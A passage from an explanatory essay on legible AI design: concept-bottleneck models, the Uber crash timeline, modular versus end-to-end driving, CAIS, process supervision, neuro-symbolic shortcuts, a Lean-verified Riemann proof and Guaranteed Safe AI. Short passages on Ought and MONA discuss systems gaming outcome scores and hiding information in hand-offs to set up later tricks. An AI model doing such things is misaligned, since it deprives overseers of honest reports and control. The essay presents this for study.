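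A LessWrong post, also titled *Steerling-8B* like the announcement, objected that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. The exact sum largely answers this objection, because a concept's contribution does change the score. But a concept may still carry information that its name doesn't describe. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this risk, giving the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender.

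Guide Labs tried to prevent leakage by often replacing the model's own concepts with the labelled ones during training. It phased this out in the last 150 billion tokens because the finished model has to work without labels. It also penalised overlap between named and unnamed concepts, but the penalty detects only linear relationships. The overlap rose sharply late in the main training run, which had not happened in smaller trials.

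The company reports that concepts account for about 88 per cent of the size of the contributions to a token's score. That figure is a poor measure of how much of an answer a person could read, because it includes unnamed concepts, which outnumber the named ones three to one. The module also accounts for only about 4 per cent of the parameters. The rest form the network that computes the concept scores, and that network is as opaque as the benefits office's extraction step, which Madsen and colleagues do not dispute.

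The link to training data is looser than the announcement suggests. The system uses a separate index to retrieve passages that resemble the output. According to the technical account, this measures similarity and doesn't show which passages caused the output.

### What Steerling-8B gives up

Guide Labs says that Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within roughly 10 per cent of the scores of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The comparison doesn't show how much legibility affects performance, because the models also differ in training data and method. Steerling-8B's scores on a test of general knowledge fell by about a quarter from their peak during the main training run. The company blamed a schedule that hid too many words, which is a problem with diffusion training rather than with concepts. But Guide Labs had chosen diffusion partly for legibility,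 because removing a word to see what changes is a more meaningful test on a model trained with missing words.

Guide Labs tested removing the remainder, so that everything had to pass through the concepts, but kept it because the model lost too much ability. This is more direct evidence that making a network's inner parts readable can reduce its ability.

The concepts were also less useful as controls than the announcement implied. Near the end of the main training run, Guide Labs tried to steer the model's writing towards 72 randomly chosen concepts, and a language model scored the results from 0 to 2. Turning up a concept inside the network made it appear more strongly than asking for it in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91), but the quality of the writing fell from 1.59 to 0.97. About a third of the concepts never activated at any strength. Guide Labs concluded that the model had never been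 trained to respond to such changes, and later added training for this.

### How far these models are from the frontier

Steerling-8B is the largest of these models trained from scratch, but it is small by current standards. Its training took about 7.6 × 10²² operations. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 130 times as many. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

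Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary models and versions with a concept module at many sizes, across a thousandfold range of computation, to find out whether the module's penalty grows with model size. They conclude that the penalty is small and fixed. Parameter counts support part of this conclusion, since a fixed library of concepts takes up about 89 per cent of a model with 10 million parameters, 4 per cent of Steerling-8B and, by their calculation, under 1 per cent of a frontier model.

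The forecasts for larger models are much less certain. The versions with concepts improved faster as computation increased, but Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the smallest ones starting at a disadvantage, because the concept library took up most of their parameters. In the fitted curves, the estimated limit on prediction error (lower is better) has a 90 per cent interval from about 0.1 to 2.5 for diffusion models with concepts, and from about 2.0 to 2.8 for ordinary diffusion models. These ranges overlap, so it is unclear which kind would do better at very large scale. Steerling-8B did slightly worse than its curve predicted, with an error of 2.72 against a forecast of 2.61.

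Gao and colleagues found that making a weight-sparse model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed made it both more capable and easier to read. But they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and sparse models use hardware inefficiently at any size. They don't expect to train a readable frontier model this way, and instead propose building a series of readable models up to the level of OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, and looking for patterns that recur in ordinary models. They have also begun training sparse models alongside ordinary ones, translating between the two at each layer. In an early test, changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark also changed which mark the ordinary model preferred.

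## Pipelines of separate modules with readable hand-offs

Guide Labs and OpenAI tried to make the inside of a network readable. Engineers can instead leave each network opaque and make the hand-offs between them readable, as the benefits office did when its language model passed a table to Rule 14. Self-driving cars are the most useful example, because companies have built them with and without readable hand-offs, and investigators have traced a fatal crash through the stages of one system.

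### From sensors to steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical design for self-driving cars. Perception software turns sensor data into a list of objects, with a type, position and speed for each. Prediction software estimates where each object will go over the next several seconds. Planning software then chooses a trajectory for the car, and a control layer converts it into steering, throttle and braking commands.

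An engineer can read an entry in the list, such as "cyclist, 22 metres ahead, moving right", and compare it with the video. The entry doesn't show why the perception software, which may be a large neural network, reported a cyclist. But if the planner receives only the list, the list is a complete record of its input. Engineers can also test the planner alone by giving it a list they wrote themselves, and can replace one module without rebuilding the rest.

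### A fatal crash, stage by stage

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the hand-offs from the car's data. The table condenses the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

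| Seconds before impact | Perception | Prediction | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path; not in the car's way | No evasive plan |
| 5.2 | Other | Static | No evasive plan |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | No evasive plan |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane | No evasive plan |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and next lane | No evasive plan |
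| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | No evasive plan |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane | No evasive plan |
| 1.5 | Other | Static; partly in the car's way | Steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way | Steering around her no longer possible; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way | Slow gradually and sound an alert |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but problems began when perception passed its results to prediction. Every time her label changed, the prediction software discarded her earlier positions. It then treated her as static or, if she was labelled as a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, assumed she would travel along that lane. Her positions over five seconds showed her crossing the road, but the software never combined them. It also had no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

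A separate fault in planning made the crash worse. Uber worried about false alarms, so when avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software suppressed braking for one second. This gave the software time to check the hazard or the human operator time to take over. After that second, the car could no longer avoid the collision within Uber's braking limits. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to soften an impact, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

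By a rough calculation from these figures, a correct prediction at 2.6 seconds would have been just early enough for the car to stop in time, if it had reacted immediately. The car was then about 48 metres away, travelling at 44.6 mph, and needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's limits (deceleration of up to 7 m/s², building up by at most 5 m/s² each second).

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a crash. Uber could make these specific repairs because the hand-offs showed where the faults were. With an end-to-end network, engineers would have known only that the car reacted too late, and would have had to retrain the network and test whether that fixed the problem.

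But the hand-offs don't show why the label kept changing, and nobody was reading them that night. The operator was looking at her phone, and the software didn't alert her when it suppressed braking. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

### What a hand-off loses

A hand-off can include only the information its format allows. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives the example of a detector that outputs a box and a label for each object and omits the rest of the scene. A planner that receives "pedestrian, standing, two metres from the kerb" can't take into account that the pedestrian is waving the car on. Engineers could add a field for gestures, but only if they think of it. A single label also omits uncertainty. If the perception software estimates a 50 per cent chance of a bicycle, 30 per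 cent of a vehicle and 20 per cent of a pedestrian, but passes on only "bicycle", the planner can't take the other two possibilities into account.

Errors also accumulate. If three stages each handle 99 per cent of situations correctly and their failures are independent, the whole chain handles

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.970

or 97 per cent. Real failures are rarely independent. A later stage may absorb an earlier mistake, or amplify it, as Uber's prediction software did with the changing labels.

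*Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) adds that separately trained modules have inconsistent objectives. Suppose engineers train a detector to place boxes accurately on average. A half-metre error on a parked car 80 metres away then counts as much as the same error on a child at the kerb. The second error matters far more for planning, but the detector's training doesn't account for that.

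### One network from camera to trajectory

End-to-end training removes these constraints. In 2016, researchers at Nvidia trained a network to predict a steering angle directly from camera images. Anything visible in the images could influence the prediction, and training adjusted every layer to improve it. However, engineers no longer had a list of objects to check.

Intermediate designs keep separate modules and train them together. UniAD, which Yihan Hu and colleagues published in 2023, has modules for tracking objects, mapping the road, predicting motion and planning. Training penalizes errors in both the readable outputs and the final plan, as with a jointly trained concept bottleneck, so planning errors can change how the perception module works.

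The modules exchange vectors of numbers, though, and the software decodes the readable boxes from those vectors separately. The planner can therefore use information in a vector that doesn't appear in the box, just as a concept score can carry information beyond the concept it is named for. A correct box is good evidence that perception worked, but weaker evidence about why the car turned. UniAD does use one readable output directly in its last step, which shifts the trajectory away from where it predicts other road users will be.

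Even an end-to-end network can lose information at an internal hand-off that people can't read. According to *MOJITO* (2026), most existing designs compress the scene into a set of features and pass them to a separate planner, which can't go back to the sensor data for more detail.

### What the companies chose

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, described an intermediate design in December 2025. Waymo can train the modules jointly, and they exchange learned vectors, but the system also produces explicit objects and road features, which Waymo uses to check safety. Another layer on the car checks the planned trajectory. Nvidia described a different combination in January 2026. Its Alpamayo models produce a written explanation along with a trajectory, and its software for Mercedes-Benz runs an end-to-end system beside a conventional one that provides safety limits.

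Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving systems, has made the most detailed case for separate modules. In 2016 Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua, two of its leaders, constructed mathematical problems in which an end-to-end system needs exponentially more training examples than a modular one to become extremely accurate. They didn't prove that driving is such a problem. The company still favoured a system of several components in 2024, when it argued that a single network would struggle with rare situations.

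Tesla instead replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets with one end-to-end network, according to the release notes for the 2024 version of its driving software. Explaining the change in October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the work, said that some trade-offs are easy for people to judge but hard to program. One of his examples was a car that must either drive through a large puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. He added that the network can also output readable information, such as a three-dimensional map of occupied space. Wayve, a British company, prefers end-to-end learning because it expects a learned driving system to transfer to new cities and vehicles without detailed maps.

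Crash records can't show which architecture is safer. Waymo's cars use lidar (laser sensors that measure distance) and detailed maps, whereas Tesla's rely mainly on cameras, so a difference in safety could come from the equipment. No published road trial appears to isolate the effect of architecture.

Simulators allow cleaner tests of planning. In 2023 Daniel Dauner and colleagues gave several planners the same ready-made lists of objects. A mostly rule-based planner, which generated 15 candidate trajectories and scored each one, drove better than the learned planners, although some of them were better at predicting what a human driver would have done. Learned planners have since beaten it in the same simulator. Because the lists were supplied, the test didn't measure how much information is lost in perception.

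Some early evidence for end-to-end driving was also weaker than it looked. In 2023, Jiang-Tian Zhai and colleagues showed that a small network with no camera input could match leading systems at predicting the human driver's trajectory on a popular benchmark. The network used only the car's own recent motion and a general direction to follow. Matching that trajectory on recorded data is weak evidence of how a system would handle a pedestrian.

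Developers of machine translation settled the same argument sooner. Older systems looked up phrases in a table, reordered them and scored the result for fluency with a separate model. Engineers could often trace a bad translation to an entry in the table. In 2016 Google introduced a single network and reported about 60 per cent fewer errors on average in human comparisons on several language pairs. Sutton's argument about computing power suggests that driving will follow, but translation errors are rarely fatal, and developers had millions of translated sentences to learn from. In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 80 million miles driven, so driving data contain few examples of the most serious failures. Engineers working on driving therefore have a stronger reason to keep hand-offs they can check.

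### General AI as a collection of services

Some researchers want to build far more capable AI from bounded parts. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) criticised the habit of imagining a superintelligent system as one mind pursuing its own goals, and proposed Comprehensive AI Services as an alternative. Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that does a bounded task with bounded resources in bounded time. Researchers produce one by choosing an objective and a space of possible systems, then searching that space. Some services would do AI research, so the collection could develop new services it lacked. This would make the collection general even if no single service was. In a 2018 EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler described agents as products of such a system rather than its centre.

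The writer Gwern Branwen had already argued in 2016 that competition would push AI tools towards becoming agents. A firm that buys a service to recommend trades will want one that also carries out the trades, since waiting for human approval takes time. Drexler's framework allows agents with limited tasks, so the objection applies mainly to agents with open-ended goals. But the framework doesn't explain what would stop a firm from loosening the limits whenever doing so was profitable.

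The proposal also guarantees less legibility than it may seem to. Ought (2022) pointed out that Drexler's services have clear roles but that developers still train each one on outcomes. A reader might know what a service is for but not how it works. After capable language models arrived, Drexler returned to the proposal in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* and still treated general intelligence as something a flexible system of services could have. Developers have partly followed this pattern by connecting models to search engines, databases and other software, but they usually give one general-purpose model many roles instead of building a narrow service for each.

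### Supervising the process

Ought, a nonprofit research lab, wanted developers to judge a system by its steps. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun explained the idea in 2022, using a business adviser as one example. Developers could train the adviser on which past decisions made money, or train it to imitate decisions that a well-informed supervisor approves before anyone knows the result. Ought preferred the second method, process supervision, because it works when outcomes take decades to appear and gives the system no outcome score to game.

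A process-based system breaks a long task into short steps that make sense on their own. To find out whether iron supplements help a particular patient, it might search for studies, check whether each was a randomised trial on similar people, discard the weak ones and summarise the rest. People can demonstrate and correct each step separately.

Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledged the main difficulty. Once a developer has such a system and a measure of its overall success, end-to-end training can almost always improve the score, but the steps gradually lose their separate meanings. They suggested that part of the system could review proposed changes and reject any that made the steps' roles less distinct. One commenter asked why a company would keep such a rule when dropping it would improve results, but thought modular systems might survive anyway because a company can reuse one vision module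 in many products and spread the cost of training it.

Ought applied the approach in Elicit, a research assistant for reviewing scientific papers, which became a separate company in 2023. A January 2025 note in *Thoughts on process-based supervision* gives MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", as the newer name for a related training method. MONA rewards each step according to whether an overseer expects it to be useful, not according to what it later leads to. The system therefore gets no reward for using one step to set up a trick in a later one. This removes one incentive to hide information in a hand-off, but the network that performs each step remains opaque.

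### Conjecture's cognitive emulation

*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), from the London start-up Conjecture, proposed building AI systems that copy the way people reason. Such a system would be good at chess "for the same reasons humans are good at chess". The proposal used the word "Magic" for any computation that works without people understanding why. Developers would use as little Magic as possible and keep track of where it remained. They would put explicit steps around small, specialised models. They should also be able to replace a person in a larger organisation with one of these systems without much change in behaviour. Conjecture hoped that the systems' abilities would be predictable because they would have familiar human limits.

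Readers of the LessWrong version of *Cognitive Emulation* asked for a concrete research plan, which the company had withheld for fear of helping competitors. Some thought the approach resembled failed attempts at AI from before deep learning. One pointed out that having many components doesn't make a system interpretable, so designers must demonstrate interpretability for each architecture. Another replied that developers could at least read and edit an artificial system's weights and rerun it thousands of times, which they can't do with a human brain. Reading weights is far from understanding them, but repeated tests would be an advantage.

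Conjecture accepted that its route would be slower. It also wrote in *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) that its systems would deliberately be less powerful than superintelligence, because it knew of no safe way to build opaque systems that powerful. This answers the objection that the systems would be too weak only if other developers accept the same limit.

Conjecture has published little evidence that the method works at scale. Leahy and Alfour (2024) presented a broader plan for 2025 and beyond in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, which was still the newest article listed on the company's *Our Story* page in June 2026. According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, Leahy, who co-founded Conjecture, led it until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligence.

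## Systems that join neural networks to symbolic rules, programs and proofs

Conjecture planned to put explicit steps around small neural networks. Researchers in neuro-symbolic AI have long worked on similar combinations. They use neural networks for tasks such as reading handwriting, and use symbolic components to reason by applying stated rules to explicit symbols. Which part of the system a person can read depends on where the network is placed.

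| Design | What people can read | What stays opaque |
|---|---|---|
| A network turns raw input into symbols, and a logic program reasons from them | The symbols and the rules | How the network chose each symbol |
| Developers train a network, then convert it into rules or code | The whole finished system, if it is short enough | Nothing, provided the code replaces the network |
| A network writes a program or proof, and separate software checks it | The program or proof, and the statement of what it should achieve | How the network came up with it |

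The benefits office's table and Rule 14 belong in the top row.

### Training a network through a rule

Researchers often have no correct symbols to check a neural network's output against, because labelling them all would cost too much. Instead, they supply only the final answers and train the network through the rule that computes those answers from its symbols. DeepProbLog, which Robin Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, works this way. In its standard demonstration, the training data are pairs of images of handwritten digits, with each pair labelled only with the digits' sum.

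The system considers every combination of symbols the network might have seen, and adds up the probabilities of those that lead to a given answer. Suppose the rule computes the exclusive-or (XOR) of two binary digits, which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. The network is 90 per cent sure that the first picture shows a 1 and 20 per cent sure that the second does. The answer is 1 if the digits are "1, 0" or "0, 1", so its probability is

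0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

If the correct answer is 1, training adjusts the network to raise this number. The rule is one line long, and anyone can redo the calculation.

### Right answers from wrong symbols

Now suppose the network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

| Pictures show | Network reads | XOR of what it read | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
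| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reversed network gets every answer right while misreading every symbol. The error doesn't show up in the probabilities either. The reversed network would assign a probability of 10 per cent to a 1 in the first picture and 80 per cent to a 1 in the second, which again gives 0.74. Training therefore doesn't favour the correct reading, and more examples of the same kind wouldn't help.

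Emanuele Marconato and colleagues analysed this problem in 2023 under the name "reasoning shortcuts". It differs from concept leakage, where a score carries more information than its name describes, because each symbol here carries exactly one digit's worth of information but has the wrong name.

The mistake matters when someone reads the symbols or uses the network with another rule. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a car must stop for both pedestrians and red lights, so a network that confuses the two still stops whenever it should. If engineers reuse the network in an ambulance, with a rule that allows passing red lights in an emergency, it may mistake a pedestrian for a red light and fail to stop.

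The number of shortcuts depends on the rule, the network and the training data. If one network reads each binary digit separately, it can read 0 and 1 correctly, swap them, label both 0 or label both 1. Only the first two always give the right XOR, and the swap is a shortcut. If a network takes both pictures as input at once, it can give either of two readings with the right XOR for each of the four possible pairs. That makes 2⁴ = 16 schemes with perfect scores, only one of which reads every digit correctly.

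Gaps in the data create shortcuts even for addition. If the training data contain only 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6, a network can read 2 as 1, 3 as 4 and 4 as 5 and still get both sums right. It would then answer 9 when shown a 3 and a 4. Adding 3 + 3 = 6 to the training data would rule this out, because 3 is the only digit that gives 6 when added to itself.

No general figure exists for how often trained systems learn such shortcuts. In 2024, Samuele Bortolotti and colleagues released software that counts the possible shortcuts for a given rule and data set, so developers can check for them before training. They also tested a range of models and concluded that getting good-quality symbols was far from a solved problem, with or without built-in rules.

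The remedies add information that the answers lack. A single labelled 0 rules out the swap. So does a second task, such as computing AND (1 only if both digits are 1), because the swapped network would output 1 for two zeros. The network that sees both pictures at once could still exchange "0, 1" and "1, 0", which have the same XOR and AND, so it must also be designed to read the digits separately. Requiring the network to redraw the pictures from its symbols stops it from merging two digits into one, but doesn't rule out a consistent swap. Marconato and colleagues later proposed combining several networks that have learned different readings. Where the networks disagree, the system marks the symbol as uncertain, which at least warns the reader.

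### Turning a trained network into code

Developers can also train a network on a task, copy its behavior into a simpler model, and discard the network. In 2018, Osbert Bastani and colleagues trained a network to play games and fitted a decision tree to its moves. A tree fitted only to the network's games soon gets into positions the network never reached, so they let the tree play, used the network to find the move it would have made in each position, and fitted the tree again. They gave extra weight to positions where a wrong move does more damage. The tree was small enough for software to prove that it would never miss the ball in a simplified version of the video game Pong.

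In 2024, Eric Michaud, Max Tegmark and colleagues developed a method for converting neural networks into Python code. For binary addition, for example, a small network reads the two numbers one column at a time, from the right, and keeps a few internal values as its memory. If those values always fall into two clusters, software can replace them with a single bit. The software then tabulates how the bit and the output change with each pair of digits, and searches for a short formula that fits. The bit turns out to be the carry, and each output digit is the XOR of the two input digits and the carry. The method solved 32 of 62 such tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 failed when asked to write the program directly.

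Rudin's objection to imitations applies if the owner keeps running the network and shows people the code, but not if the code replaces the network, since the code then makes the decision. A bigger limitation is that these networks were small and did tasks that short programs can do. Nobody has reason to expect a short program that does everything a language model does.

### Networks that write for a checker

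For many tasks, a language model can write a program that people can use without knowing how the model came up with it. In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch used a language model to write short programs that construct mathematical objects. Separate software scored each object, and the best programs went back to the model as examples to improve on. One program produced a collection of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid, the largest known of its kind. The previous record was 496. In a related problem, researchers reading a winning program noticed an unfamiliar symmetry, which would have been much harder to spot in a list of points, and used it to get a better result.

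Testing checks a program only on the cases someone has tried, while a proof covers every possible case. Lean is a programming language in which people write both programs and mathematical proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes a general-purpose AI that rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and then proved the new code correct for every possible input. The main requirement, that decompressing a compressed file must give back the original, is easy to state.

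In work of this kind, people may write almost nothing. When Anthropic had Claude formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, people contributed the one-line statement of the theorem, some comments on priorities and some encouragement. Claude finished after eleven days. Mathematicians had understood a proof of that theorem since the 1990s, but they did not already have a proof of the next famous result that Claude proved.

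### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at points on a single line, the complex numbers with real part ½. The function is closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed, and if the conjecture is true, the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a generalised version of it. He released 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files instead of a conventional written proof, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). The serious work ran from 6 October to 16 November.

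Alpöge had chosen the approach. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved an analogous result for function fields, which resemble the whole numbers but are easier to work with. One technique in Stepanov's argument fails for whole numbers, so Alpöge looked for a substitute. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports a footnote in which he admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He said that his account of them, which came from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense", but that the Lean code should settle any doubt.

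### How others checked it

Lean can accept code that doesn't prove the intended theorem, because the author may have stated a different theorem or assumed the conclusion. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore recommends checking whether the build includes the main theorem and whether the proof uses anything beyond Lean's standard axioms.

The Lean and Mathlib communities announced on 21 November that they had "full confidence" in the proof (Mathlib is a shared library of formalised mathematics). Their statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints, gives four grounds:

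- The theorem is Mathlib's own statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which specialists had already examined.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is identical to Mathlib's.
- Several checkers, written by different people in different languages, accepted the exported proof.

Using several checkers guards against a bug in any one of them. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a mistake in one version of the kernel is unlikely to recur in another. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, if standard set theory is sound. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran some of the tests himself and found that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. One checker took just under 28 minutes and another a little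 over three minutes.

Alpöge's employer listed its shares on the stock market that same week, so it had an obvious interest in a spectacular result. But people don't have to take the company's word for it, because anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat the check, and the checkers don't depend on Claude.

People still had to read the statement of the theorem, which is short. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the work that the formal version comes from. In words, the statement is that for every complex number s, if zeta of s is 0 and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is ½. The statement excludes 1 because Lean has to give the zeta function a value there, although mathematicians leave it undefined. A reader needs to know this to be sure that the exception isn't a mistake, and must also trust Mathlib's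 definition of the zeta function. Specialists can manage this, whereas reading the proof at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 600 days.

### A correct proof that nobody understood

Every line of Alpöge's code follows a stated rule, and the checkers tested this code itself. It is therefore a completely faithful record of why the theorem is true, but no one could follow it as a whole. Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*.

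On the same day, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome and a former doctoral student of Conrad's, released an unfinished 940-page proof written without AI. Experts could read it, unlike the proof that passed every check. Conrad thought it credible and free of major gaps, though Masullo himself said it was not fit for submission. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that about ninety people and their coding agents then translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also found that one step, on which everything depended, was equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. The proof therefore assumed what it set out to prove, which an expert reader had missed.

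Conrad's complaint has some merit, because mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true and what else the same reasoning might prove. It is weaker as an argument for withholding the proof, because other people began working to understand the code as soon as it was public.

### Shorter versions, then explanations

Alpöge had mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, which many news reports repeated. On 23 November he said this was a joke, but acknowledged that the code contained a lot of unnecessary material. Techno-Science (2026) reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published two new editions that prove the same results. One has about 76,000 lines, not counting comments and blanks. The other has about 300,000 because they wrote it to be read. Michael Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, finished checking the shorter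 edition the next day, and the software found no errors.

The shortened proof is 99.6 per cent shorter than the original. Software checks it from start to finish, so nobody has to trust that it matches the original, whereas a summary cut that much would normally be untrustworthy. Methods for explaining neural networks offer nothing comparable, because a description 99.6 per cent shorter than a network can't replace it.

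Bartosz Naskręcki's online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components and links them to the Lean code. The overall plan has three stages.

1. A long piece of number theory puts a ceiling on certain sums over the primes, which measure how far the primes stray from their expected density. Up to a number x, the combined sum stays below about x^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε can be as small as you like. This holds at every point of certain ranges, from Y to Y^(3/2), which lie as far out as anyone wants to go.
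2. A zero of the zeta function with real part greater than ½ would be incompatible with that ceiling, so there aren't any.
3. The zeros are symmetrical about the line, so there are none on the other side either, apart from the negative even integers.

Stages 2 and 3 use familiar mathematics, and the difficulty is all in the ceiling. To get it, the proof chains together about √x transformations called theta lifts. Alpöge credits Claude with the length of the chain. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* summarises Rubinstein's account, which presents the core argument in 15 steps. A central idea is to construct objects that must be highly divisible and also cannot be very large. (The simplest conflict of this sort is a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and lies between −999 and 999. It can only be 0.)

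These accounts vary widely in length and in how much they leave unproved. Rubinstein had Claude, Codex and Gemini write a 265-page exposition, which is still incomplete, and later produced a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University published a 73-page account that lists exactly which steps the reader must take on trust. Two longer reconstructions use ordinary mathematical language, one of 1,155 pages by Naskręcki and another of 1,687 pages. According to Root.cz, AI did much of the work on both, and no independent person had reviewed either in full by 1 December.

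All of these are after-the-fact explanations, and an AI-written sentence about the proof can be as wrong as one about a network's activations. But a reader who doubts a step can look up the Lean code for it. If the step isn't there in a recognisable form, someone can write it in Lean and see whether it passes the proof checker. Alpöge's critics and admirers can settle a disagreement this way, but readers of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can't do the same for an explanation of one activation.

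On 2 December Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, posted a six-page note called *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. It draws on Sernau and Rubinstein's work and leaves out the computational detail to show the central mechanism. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) says the proof is accessible at last, though it also reports the 250,000-page joke as fact. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" by the result but pointed out that no human yet fully understood it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules, which its president said date from "a pre-AI era", require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

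Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, had argued in the summer that his field should give less credit for proving something first and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result and finding "its right proof rather than its first proof". He called AI's record at exposition "decidedly mixed", because AI dwells on trivial points and hurries past interesting ones. The Riemann proof is a good test of that judgement. In under two weeks, people using AI produced much shorter proofs and at least five written accounts, but it is too early to say how many mathematicians have learned the argument from them.

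### Guaranteed Safe AI

Software can certify a proof that nobody understands, and it might be able to do the same for an AI system. David "davidad" Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Tegmark, proposed this in 2024 in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their framework has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. If certainty isn't achievable, the verifier can instead prove that the probability of harm is below some limit.

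For example, an AI system could control the gates of a reservoir, using a world model in which the water never rises faster than half a metre an hour, and opening the gates takes an hour and then stops the rise. The specification is that the level must stay below 10 metres. If the verifier can prove that the system always starts to open the gates by the time the water reaches 9 metres, the level can't exceed 9.5 metres. People would have to understand only the world model, the specification and the checker, even if the system chose its actions with a huge opaque network and the proof ran to millions of lines.

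People still have to supply an accurate model and a complete specification, which is the hard part. In the example, the proof is worthless if a storm raises the water by a metre an hour. A system that empties the reservoir onto the village downstream also satisfies the specification, because it doesn't mention the village. Andrew Dickson made a broader argument about models in 2024, saying that for most of the dangers people worry about, such as engineered diseases, no one has the theory or the measurements to build a model that would support strong guarantees.

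Writing the specification may be harder still. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line, and specialists agree on what it means even though no one has proved it. "Do not harm people" has no comparable statement. Even a simple rule such as "never hit a pedestrian" depends on a network to decide what counts as a pedestrian, and Marconato's driving example shows that such a network can pass every test of its behaviour while confusing pedestrians with red lights. The verifier's proof would then apply to the symbol "pedestrian" without establishing that the car avoids real pedestrians.

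Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications are hard to write. They suggest starting with narrow uses, ruling out clearly unacceptable outcomes without trying to define everything people value, and having AI systems draft models and specifications for people to review. This is most convincing for a task like compressing files, where the specification would be short enough for somebody to notice an error. For a power grid or a hospital, the specification could grow as XCON's rules did, until nobody could say what all its clauses together allowed, even if each one was readable.

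## Reasoning written out in words

Language models do most of their reasoning in ordinary prose, which no program can check as strictly as Lean checks every line of a formal proof. Before answering a hard question, a modern model writes a chain of thought, sometimes thousands of tokens long. Developers adopted the technique to get better answers, and Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, credits it with most of the advances in AI reasoning over the past two years. It also gave developers a record that anyone can read, and they didn't have to design a format for it.

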